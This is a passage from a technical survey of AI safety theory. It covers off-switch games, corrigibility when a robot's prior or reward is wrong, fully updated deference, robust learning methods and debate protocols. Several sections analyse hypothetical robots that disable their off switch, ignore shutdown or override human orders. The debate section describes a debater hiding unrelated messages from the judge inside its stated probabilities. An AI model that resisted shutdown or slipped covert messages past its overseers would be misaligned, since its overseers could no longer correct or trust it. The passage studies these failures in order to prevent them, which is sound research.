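
where the averages are over the robot's own belief about U. This can't be negative. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative, deferring is strictly better. For example, if U is +3 or −1 with equal probability, acting is worth 1 and deferring is worth 1.5.

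Deferring is valuable because the human's decision depends on U. If the switch were triggered at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

The proof holds for any prior, even a wrong one, so a robot that considers the human rational expects to lose nothing by deferring. But a wrong prior can remove its strict preference for deferring, and then a slight doubt about the human's rationality is enough to make the robot stop deferring.

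### When the prior leaves out the harm

Suppose the robot is sure that U is +1 or +3, with equal probability, but U is actually −10. The robot expects a rational human to allow the action in either case, so deferring and acting are both worth 2 to it. If it expects the human to wrongly block the action 5 percent of the time, deferring is worth only 1.9. The robot then acts without deferring, and the human loses 10, although they would almost certainly have switched the robot off if given the chance.

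| The robot's belief about U | Acting | Deferring to a rational human | Deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or +3, equally likely | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| −10 with probability 10%, otherwise +1 or +3, equally likely | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.66 |

In the second row, the robot defers again. It does so whenever it gives −10 a probability above about 1 percent, because the harm is so much larger than the benefit.

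Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the comparison to any belief about U. Let r⁺ be the probability that the human allows a good action and r⁻ the probability that they block a bad one. Deferring beats acting when

P(U < 0) · r⁻ · (average harm of a bad action) > P(U ≥ 0) · (1 − r⁺) · (average benefit of a good action).

Deferring is better for the robot when the harm it expects the human to prevent exceeds the benefit it expects them to block. (This condition comes from the paper's proof because the printed theorem has a wrong subscript.) If the prior excludes harm, the robot expects the human to prevent none, so any mistake it expects them to make leaves acting better than deferring, however reliable the human actually is.

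These probabilities and averages are enough only if human mistakes are equally likely at high and low stakes, although Wängberg and colleagues say they are enough for any pattern of error. Suppose good actions are worth 0.1 or 10, equally often, and the human wrongly blocks half of the first kind and none of the second. The formula gives an average loss of 1.26 per good action, but the true average is 0.025. A robot that used the formula would defer too rarely to someone who is careful when the stakes are high. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also object that in this model an irrational human is someone who minimizes their own utility. They model the human as making noisy comparisons instead, and still find that a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. The prior is common knowledge in their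 game, so it can't be wrong.

A wrong prior can do much more harm to the users it leaves out than to the average user. Suppose 5 percent of a robot's users are in the −10 group and the rest are split evenly between +1 and +3, but the prior leaves out the first group. The robot then always acts, and the average user gets 1.40 instead of the 1.78 that deferring would give. In general, if the prior misplaces a share ζ of the users, the average regret is at most 2ζ times the range of possible payoffs, by the same argument as the 2ζ lemma. The guarantee for the population therefore weakens gradually as ζ grows. But each user in the missing group gets −10 instead of −0.5, and such a user's loss is limited only by the size of the possible harm.

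### A sign error in the reward

The prior can also be right while the reward function built on it is wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives a robot the choice between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then seems to be worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the robot takes it whatever the human orders and whatever it learns about θ. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5 percent of cases and contributes −2.5 to the expected reward, which no human policy can make positive.

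An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the robot values shutting down at 0. If the programmers instead hard-wire the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. But the disaster returns if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work.

Carey tries two repairs. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when nothing is wrong, so the robot is useless. The other repair gives the robot the same reward for shutting down that it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for instance because the switch contains useful parts.

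Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified module that can override the rest of the system, rather than on a correct prior and reward function. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

### Missing and surplus features

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents Carey and Milli et al. as disagreeing about whether it is desirable for an assistant to treat a shutdown as evidence of what the human wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that some disobedience is good. In the paper's setup, a human who sometimes makes mistakes gives orders, and the robot infers from them how much the human cares about each feature of an action. If the robot's model is right, the best such robot does at least as well as one that always obeys. As it learns,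 it comes to follow an order only when that order is the best one.

A robot whose model is missing a feature the human cares about can disobey good orders. Suppose three routes differ in speed, and the human orders the middle one because it is quiet. If speed is the only feature in the robot's model, then unless it gives speed no weight, it will rate either the fastest or the slowest route above the middle one and override the order. With ten possible actions, only two can ever be the single best if the model has one feature, but normally any of them can be if it has ten.

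In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some earned less reward than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first, but still learned the right weights. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also find that a wrong assumption about how noisy the human's choices are can change the actions of a fully Bayesian robot, though it is harmless under maximum likelihood.

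They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders unconditionally (ten in the simulation). For each order, it fits the weights to that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the same action. A robot with the right features would nearly always choose the same action, so if the choices often differ, the robot keeps obeying permanently. In simulations, a robot with this test got more reward than one without it when features were missing, and as much when none were.

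The test can only detect gaps that affect the orders given during it. If a missing feature matters in one situation out of 1,000, a test of ten orders has a 99 percent chance of missing it. Carey describes a more fundamental flaw in a related test of how well the robot predicts the human's orders. Suppose the robot's model treats two different actions as one, and the robot always performs the worse one when it chooses that action. The human keeps ordering the better one, the robot counts each order as a correct prediction, and it passes the test with a perfect score. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

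### Fully updated deference

Even without missing features, a robot becomes less obedient as it learns. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an argument that MIRI directed at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. MIRI argues that a robot defers only while it can still learn from people. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and a robot that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off before then.

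Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information in their game, whereas a real robot could disable the switch, learn about the action's utility, U, in some other way and then decide. Suppose U is −10 or +2 with equal probability, and the human errs 5 percent of the time. Deferring then has an expected utility of 0.70. Disabling the switch, watching the human until U is clear and acting only if U is positive has an expected utility of 1, minus any utility lost by watching. If that loss is less than 0.3, the robot disables the switch.

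With a correct prior, this also benefits the human, who gets more than 0.70 on average. A robot that knows exactly what people want doesn't need an off switch, except as protection against other faults. The argument is therefore strongest when the prior is wrong. The robot then concentrates its belief on the least bad of its false hypotheses and becomes confident in the wrong objective after the switch has stopped working.

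Astral Codex Ten illustrates such a prior with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has reason to consult people about it. But no answer can change its goal of making paperclips, because its prior contains no other goal. Developers can't keep the AI deferential by making it believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing about their wishes, because then pressing the off switch would reveal nothing either.

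### Would a wider prior be enough?

Developers could try to give the robot a prior wide enough to include the true objective. Milli and colleagues recommend a modest version of this, which is to include surplus features. Carey objects that a robot can't compute with every possible world and value function, so developers will need approximations, which can contain errors of their own. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if the prior contains every combination of reward and bias, behaviour alone can't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite.

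Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to defer but also makes it less useful, and this loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

Giving the truth some probability is also not enough to make a robot defer. A normal distribution gives some probability to every interval of values of U, but a robot with such a belief may still act alone. Suppose its belief has a mean of 1, and the human's judgement has normally distributed noise that would lead the human to wrongly block an action worth 1 about 4 percent of the time. The robot then defers only if the standard deviation of its belief is above about 0.8, which means it thinks there is at least an 11 percent chance of harm.

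Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how a low prior probability can leave the human with no way to correct the robot. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left to place, one each, with the human going first. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the human acts as if working alone, so someone building B would start with either block equally often. If the robot's prior probability for A is b and the human places a block at the side, the probability rises to

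2b / (1 + b).

For b = 0.2 this is only one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the human starts with the top block, the robot becomes certain of B. So when b is below one third, a human who wants A can't get it, even though A is in the prior and the human acts perfectly.

They fix this by having the robot expect the human to choose informative actions. The robot then takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B, whatever its prior was. The human loses nothing, because either order is fine for B. But the robot would now build the wrong shape for a person who wants B and starts at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot still responds more to what people do, which gives them more control. The method also assumes that the person wants one of the listed shapes.

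Deference can also be suboptimal when the prior is correct and the human is rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the robot knows whether the code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

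| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human can't tell which code they are approving, so they do best by allowing it only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. The best joint policy is for the robot to run old code without asking and wait only with new code, which raises the average to 1.75. Always deferring is optimal if the human sees everything the robot sees, but Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In this example, running old code without asking benefits the human, so a robot that acts alone doesn't necessarily have a wrong prior.

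### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) rewards deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The robot maximizes a weighted sum of five scores. From most to least heavily weighted, these are for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The first score is +1 if the robot waits and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.

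The weights α₁ to α₅ are far enough apart that the task can't compensate for a breach of the rules. If the task score stays between −B and B, replacing an unapproved action by waiting raises the total by at least

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅.

With B = 1 and weights of 34, 20, 17, 12 and 1, this is 20. The best policy therefore always waits, even if the robot is certain that the action is good. It would wait in the first example, where the prior left out the harm, and it would still wait if the task score had a sign error.

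If developers have to learn the scores from data, and the learned total is within ζ of the true total for every possible history, the robot's shortfall in the true total is at most 2ζ by the 2ζ lemma. An unapproved action adds at least 20 to this shortfall, so its probability is at most 2ζ/20. The same bound applies to lies, which also add at least 20 with these weights. Irreversible steps add at least 10 if the smallest penalty for them is 1, so their probability is at most 2ζ/10. The probability of any of these failures is therefore at most 0.4ζ. Nayebi's bound has the same form, with a larger constant and a term for imperfect planning.

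The guarantee degrades gracefully, but the weights multiply any errors in the scores. If each of the five scores can be off by 0.01, the total can be off by 0.84, and the bound on the probability of failure is 34 percent. Lowering that bound to about 3 percent requires every score to be accurate to within 0.001. Raising all the weights by the same factor doesn't help, because the errors grow by that factor too.

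The error must also be small for every history, not just on average. Nayebi's abstract mentions mean-squared error, but the proof uses the worst-case error.

The guarantee becomes very weak over many rounds. The bound on the probability of failure includes as a factor the sum of γ^(−t) over all rounds t, where γ is the discount factor, and this sum grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The theorem also requires each safety margin to outweigh everything that could change in later rounds. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist for γ up to about a third, and suggests capping the rewards for larger values. But the top three weights must all exceed the fourth, and all the conditions can hold together only if γ is below 1/11. The sum is then more than two billion after ten rounds.

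Waiting for approval protects people only if they use the switch well. Nayebi gives an example in which the robot is fully obedient, but the human approves everything and ends up worse off than if they had switched it off. To guarantee a benefit, the single-round theorem assumes a vigilant human, who switches the robot off whenever its action seems worse than shutdown on the evidence they have. The multi-round bound is useful only if the robot also earns the maximum task score in every round and makes no errors.

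Nayebi's approach removes one assumption, because the robot waits for approval however wrong its task objective is. The other four scores and the human must be accurate instead. This is a clear improvement for the first score, because checking whether a robot waited is far easier than describing everything a person wants. Truthfulness and irreversible effects are harder to score, and developers would probably have to learn those scores from examples. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalization, but poor coverage also lets a small average error in a learned reward cause a large loss.

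## Can a learner allow for all its hypotheses being wrong?

A robot whose prior leaves out the true objective can become confident in the least bad of its false hypotheses. Agnostic policy learning avoids this by not using hypotheses about the world, but it can need enormous amounts of data. A learner could instead keep its hypotheses but allow for all of them being false. Researchers have proposed checking whether any hypothesis fits, learning more slowly, using hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified, and planning for the worst plausible hypothesis.

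The coin learner from the first section is a simple test for all these proposals. The coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.4 and that it has probability 0.7, and starts out treating them as equally likely. It should never pay 0.55 for a ticket that pays 1 on tails, but under standard Bayesian updating it typically starts buying after about 24 flips, as the evidence increasingly favours the 0.4 hypothesis.

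### Checking whether anything fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes how a robot can detect that its hypotheses explain a person's behaviour poorly. The robot assumes Boltzmann choice and infers the consistency factor k together with the objective, rather than fixing k in advance. If the person's behaviour looks almost random under every objective in the class, the most probable k is low for all of them, which suggests that the class doesn't contain the person's objective. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input and keep its earlier beliefs.

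In the coin example, the learner can consider both k = 1, which leaves the hypotheses unchanged, and k = 0, which makes heads and tails equally likely under either hypothesis. After 1,000 flips, the odds typically favour k = 0 by hundreds of millions to one. The learner then returns to its prior, values the ticket at 0.45 and declines it.

This success depends partly on luck, because detecting a misfit doesn't determine what a learner should do next. A k of 0 happens to describe a fair coin exactly, so the enlarged class contains the truth. The prior also happens to be harmless. If it had given the 0.4 hypothesis a probability of 90 percent, the learner would have valued the ticket at 0.57 and bought it.

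Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The features in the robot's class were the efficiency of the movement and the cup's distances from the table and from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right objective. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't among the features, the robot inferred a low k for every objective.

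But the test missed the same gap when people started from a different position. Some of their movements then avoided both their body and the laptop, so the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop. The opposite error also occurred when people wanted the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once, so a single demonstration could look like a poor fit even though the class contained the right feature.

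In another study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it as it moved. When they corrected for a feature outside the robot's hypothesis class, inferring k led to significantly lower regret than fixing it. When the class contained the relevant feature, the difference wasn't significant. Inferring k helps by keeping the robot from learning the wrong thing, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

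The method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people choose. It also becomes less sensitive as the hypothesis class grows, because a flexible class usually contains something that fits a few demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues expect more varied data to help, but they have no bound on how often the method fails to detect a misfit.

### Learning more slowly

Bayesian updating can go wrong even if the class contains a good hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example of fitting curves to data for which the right curve is a flat line. For about half of the points, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus random noise. The rest lie exactly at (0, 0). The class contains polynomials up to degree 50, including the flat line, and the only false assumption is that the noise is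 equally large everywhere. With 100 points, standard updating overfits and predicts badly.

This happens because Bayesian updating rewards the combined prediction of many hypotheses. When wiggly curves agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, their combined prediction is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This matches the uneven noise better than any single curve does, even though each wiggly curve predicts y poorly. In a similar experiment with many input variables, standard updating eventually recovered, but it needed much more data with 100 variables than with 50. When the noise assumption was correct, the extra variables made no difference. Berk's theorem ensures recovery for a finite set of hypotheses, but it doesn't limit how much data that takes.

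Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^(learning rate).

A learning rate of 1 gives standard updating, and at a rate of 0 the learner keeps its prior whatever the data. The SafeBayes algorithm tests each candidate rate by going through the data in order. Before each new point, it computes the posterior from the earlier points. It then scores this posterior by the average log loss of the individual hypotheses on the new point, so the mixture gets no credit for a prediction that none of its hypotheses makes. SafeBayes chooses the rate with the lowest total loss.

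For the polynomials, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the experiment with many variables, it needed about twice as much data as it did with a correct noise model, which is reasonable when half of the points carry little information.

Grünwald proved in 2012 that, under some conditions, the average of the posteriors computed so far concentrates on the hypothesis nearest to the truth in KL divergence. One condition limits the ratio between the probabilities any two hypotheses assign to the same outcome. Normally distributed noise violates this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the polynomial example, though Grünwald and van Ommen think the condition can probably be dropped.

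The coin learner's problem is different, because the nearest hypothesis is the one that leads it to buy. A learning rate of 0.1 only delays the first purchase, from about 24 flips to about 240. SafeBayes would typically choose a rate of 1, because standard updating already settles on the nearest hypothesis.

The same formula works if it uses the loss that matters, which here is money. The learner can weight the policies of buying and declining by e^(−rate × money lost). Buying loses an average of 0.05 per flip, so after 1,000 flips at a rate of 1, the odds in favour of declining are typically around e^50. A learner that uses these weights is an agnostic learner like the one in the first section.

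### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Both coin hypotheses make an exact claim about every flip. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), a hypothesis can be less specific, giving a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes for each action. Each round, the environment can choose any distribution in the set, in response to what the learner has done. The hypothesis gives no probabilities for this choice, which is called Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel have developed this approach since 2020 under the name infra-Bayesianism.

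A hypothesis can leave an action's outcome completely unspecified by allowing every probability distribution over it. A household robot's hypothesis might give exact probabilities for how objects move but allow a wide range of behaviour from people. A hypothesis about the coin might specify only that tails has a probability of at least 0.45 whenever the learner buys a ticket.

To find the value of a hypothesis, take the worst expected reward it allows for each action and then choose the action for which this is highest. Over T rounds, the regret against a true hypothesis is

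T × (value of the hypothesis) − (expected total reward),

in the worst environment that the hypothesis allows. This differs from the regret used so far, because it compares the learner with a guaranteed reward instead of the best policy in the real environment. For some tasks with many steps, competing with the best fixed policy in hindsight takes exponentially more data as the number of steps grows. If several hypotheses are true, a learner with low regret against all of them earns nearly as much as the most favourable one guarantees.

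Appel and Kosoy's algorithm learns which hypotheses hold by running an internal betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions fall outside its set. Another bettor makes money if the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm chooses predictions that keep the total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit forever. With N hypotheses, this limits the market's total squared error against any true hypothesis to ln(2N/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of the number of rounds. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 10.6.

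The bound on regret is then, ignoring logarithmic factors in the last term,

2T · D( √(ln(2N/δ)/T) ) + (a term of order √T),

with δ set to about 1/√T. D(ε) measures how much reward the learner can lose because of hypotheses whose predictions are within roughly ε of its own. If D shrinks in proportion to ε, the regret grows only like √T, and the average loss per round goes to zero. For linear problems with a Z-dimensional class, the bound is proportional to Z√T, while Kosoy's earlier bound in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) was proportional to Z²√T. Appel and Kosoy don't provide an efficient algorithm.

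Some hypothesis in the class must still be true, meaning that in every round the real distribution lies in the set that this hypothesis gives for the chosen action, whatever happened before. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees nothing. This is still a realizability assumption, but it is much easier to satisfy because a hypothesis can be vague and still be true.

Developers can use this to repair a misspecified class if they know how wrong it might be. Widening each coin hypothesis by 0.1 in both directions gives two ranges for the probability of heads, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.8. The lower range contains the fair coin, and the ticket's worst-case value in that range is 0.50, which is less than its price. A learner must therefore stop buying the ticket to have low regret.

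If rewards lie between 0 and 1, widening a hypothesis by a total variation distance of ζ lowers its guaranteed reward by at most ζ per round. This loss is small when ζ is small, but developers have to know ζ, and D has to stay small for the wider class.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that keeps exact hypotheses but doesn't rely on the most probable one. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold s. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value among these models. If that value is zero, or if a human mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor act.

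With s = 95 percent, the coin learner at first keeps both hypotheses. It declines the ticket because the worst case, under the 0.7 hypothesis, is 0.30. After about 44 flips, the 0.4 hypothesis alone typically has more than 95 percent of the probability, so the learner drops the 0.7 hypothesis and starts buying. Raising s to 99.9 percent delays this to about 103 flips.

Adding the truth to the class changes the result, because updating rarely comes close to ruling out a true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. If the fair coin has a prior of 1 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that its posterior always stays above 0.05 percent. When it does, a learner with s = 99.95 percent always keeps the fair coin in its set and never buys.

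Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem uses the same fact. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. Consider a model that matches the real world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards, and let w be its prior probability. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − s) / w.

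Nobody has to describe E to the agent. But if w is 10^−8, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires 1 − s to be at most 10^−10.

The theorem assumes that the class contains a true model of the world. Cohen and Hutter point out that this would be a mild assumption if the class contained every computable model, but an agent using that class would be impossible to run.

For safety alone, the class may need only a suitable substitute for the true model. Any model has an altered version that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward. Suppose the class contains K models, including an altered version of each whose prior probability is at least c times the original's. Some model always has a posterior probability of at least 1/K, so until E happens, its altered version has at least c/K. If 1 − s is less than c/K, the agent never causes E by its own choice, even if every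 model is wrong about the world. With K = 1,000 and c = 0.01, s must be above 99.999 percent. The altered models must still correctly classify which actions count as E, and nothing ensures that the agent does its task well.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a pessimistic guardrail that blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high. The guardrail keeps every theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of that theory and all more probable ones. It uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate never falls below the real risk.

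Bengio and colleagues note that when the data are independent and the true theory is missing, the posterior settles on the theories nearest to it, as in Berk's theorem. But the nearest theory can underestimate harm. Suppose heads counts as harm and the guardrail blocks any action with a risk above 45 percent. Once the 0.7 hypothesis drops out, the guardrail estimates the risk at 40 percent and allows every flip, although the real risk is 50 percent.

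The 0.7 hypothesis would have been a safe stand-in, but it fitted the data too poorly to stay in consideration. A useful stand-in must predict at least as much harm as there really is and fit past observations nearly as well as the other hypotheses. This is easiest for harms that have never occurred, because a hypothesis can predict them without contradicting the data.

### What does caution cost?

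Suppose the ticket costs only 0.40, so buying it gains an average of 0.10 per flip. The table shows what each learner typically does in the long run at both prices.

| Learner | Price 0.55 (should decline) | Price 0.40 (should buy) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard or tempered updating | Buys | Buys |
| Misfit check, then back to an even prior | Declines | Buys |
| One set, with heads between 0.4 and 0.7 | Declines | Declines |
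| Two hypotheses, each widened by 0.1 | Declines | Buys |
| Pessimism without the true hypothesis | Buys | Buys |
| Pessimism with the true hypothesis and a high enough s | Declines | Buys |

The learner with one wide set never buys the cheap ticket, however many flips it sees, because its hypothesis allows the coin to change at any time. Its regret against that hypothesis is still zero, since buying has no guaranteed profit under it. If the set contained every possible coin, the learner would refuse a ticket at any price above zero. A regret bound of this kind is useful only if the class also contains a true hypothesis narrow enough to guarantee a gain from acting.

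In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for simple one-step problems, and measured this drawback. In one experiment, the agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000 (1 percent per pull, judging by their regret figures). Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to safe and risky worlds.

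| Agent | Median regret when 99% of worlds are risky | Median regret when 99% of worlds are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian with the right prior | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Bayesian that thinks 1% of worlds are risky | 609.6 | 0.4 |

In the safe case, a 1 percent prior is correct, so the last two rows agree. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret per pull, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret there corresponds to 99 such pulls. It gave up nearly all the available gain to avoid a danger that was usually absent. In risky worlds, it did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior. All the agents considered both kinds of world, so the experiment tests what happens when the prior is badly wrong, but not when the true world is missing from the agents' hypotheses.

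Bengio and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a game where an arm explodes if its reward is too high. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, a 95 percent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to zero, which prevented explosions but left little reward, and blocked few actions when α was close to one, so explosions were common. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the harm estimates over the posterior. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

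An agent that finds every action too risky can ask a mentor for help instead of doing nothing. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks less and less often. This theorem assumes realizability for both the real world and the mentor's policy, which the agent's classes must contain. The safety theorem also doesn't cover the mentor's own actions, so asking for help prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor knows how to avoid it.

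## What does debate guarantee when the human judge errs?

An agent that asks a human for help is only as safe as the human's knowledge allows. Debate is meant to help the human judge questions beyond that knowledge, by having two AI systems argue until their disagreement comes down to a question the human can answer. Most theorems about debate assume that the human answers correctly.

### What does a debate check?

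In these theorems, the right answer is M(H), whatever a long procedure M outputs when it consults a person H. Debate therefore has a kind of agnostic guarantee, relative to M(H). Realizability is the further assumption that M(H) is the answer we want.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the model with the question of whether caffeine helps students learn. M is a plan to find the relevant studies, exclude those with clear flaws and combine the rest. H decides whether a study has a clear flaw. One debater, Alice, carries out the plan and predicts, for example, that 75 percent of human raters would call a certain study flawed. If her opponent, Bob, objects, raters look at only that study, and Alice wins if close to 75 percent of them call it flawed.

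Alice wins by predicting the raters' judgments, so if most of them see a flaw that isn't there, she has to treat their mistake as the correct answer.

### How few human answers are enough?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proved that debate between two systems of unlimited ability can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. In a standard debate protocol, one debater, Alice, states what the computation's memory contains halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half of the computation, and her opponent, Bob, picks that half. After 20 such rounds, a dispute about a million steps comes down to a single step, which the judge can check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge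 has to read very few bits of a debate, even for complex tasks.

Real AI systems have limited computing power. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have Alice write out every step, after which Bob points to an alleged mistake and the judge checks only that step. Human answers also vary, so they treat each answer as random, with a fixed probability of yes for each question. They then require M to be K-Lipschitz, which means that for any other person H′,

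| P(M(H) = yes) − P(M(H′) = yes) | < K · (largest difference between H and H′ in the probability of a yes to any question).

This condition also limits the effect of small human errors. Let ζ be the largest difference between the human judge's probabilities and those of an ideal judge H′. The probability that M outputs yes is then off by less than Kζ.

K depends on how M combines the answers. Suppose M outputs yes only if the person says yes to 100 questions, and an ideal judge always would. If a real person says yes to each with probability 99 percent, M outputs yes only 37 percent of the time. K is 100 here, so M amplifies the person's errors. If M instead takes a majority vote over 99 questions, and an ideal judge always says yes to 66 of them and no to the rest, K is less than 3. A 1 percent chance of error on each question then almost never changes the result.

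The number of human answers grows in proportion to K² and doesn't depend on the length of the procedure, but the constants are very large. With K = 3, the judge in the published protocol collects about 180 million answers to the disputed question. Much smaller constants may be enough.

The Lipschitz bound does not protect against a judge who is consistently wrong. If the right answer to some question is no and the judge always says yes, ζ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this case as an open problem.

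The theorems cover the judge's verdict but not the judge's other beliefs, which a debater can influence even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the judge in this protocol has to tolerate small errors in Alice's stated probabilities. Alice can adjust these probabilities within that tolerance to tell the judge something unrelated to the question. She can convey only a little in each round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

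### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out every step takes Alice a lot of work, so researchers would like to return to breaking a claim into parts and examining only one. The obfuscated arguments problem makes this hard. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false. But to find out which one, he would have to factor the number, and no known method does that quickly for large enough numbers.

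*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes Bob's job easier by having him state a probability for each of Alice's sub-claims. Alice earns points by showing which of his probabilities is too high or too low. If one of 100 sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 1 percent chance of being false. Alice can't find a large error in his probabilities, so she gains almost nothing.

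An honest Alice whose 100 sub-claims are all true gains just as little, because each of Bob's estimates is off by only one percentage point. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so Alice loses in both. To win, an honest Alice needs a ρ-stable argument, meaning that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors tend to occur together. She must also be able to answer all the sub-questions herself. Safety requires neither condition, because Bob can limit what a dishonest Alice gains even when her argument is unstable.

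In this protocol, Bob has to assign a probability to every combination of answers, so the bound on his computation grows like 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is about a billion for ten. His guarantee holds only on average over questions, and his winning strategy depends on Alice's. Chen, Li and Xun, who corrected an error in the original definition of stability, have since developed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen.

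### Checking a sub-claim at random

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice again breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, and she loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with it.

Their example is a claim that counts as true if a majority of published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she has lied about at least a sixth of them. Checking one random paper from her list of supporting papers then exposes a lie with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. But if she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie can reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

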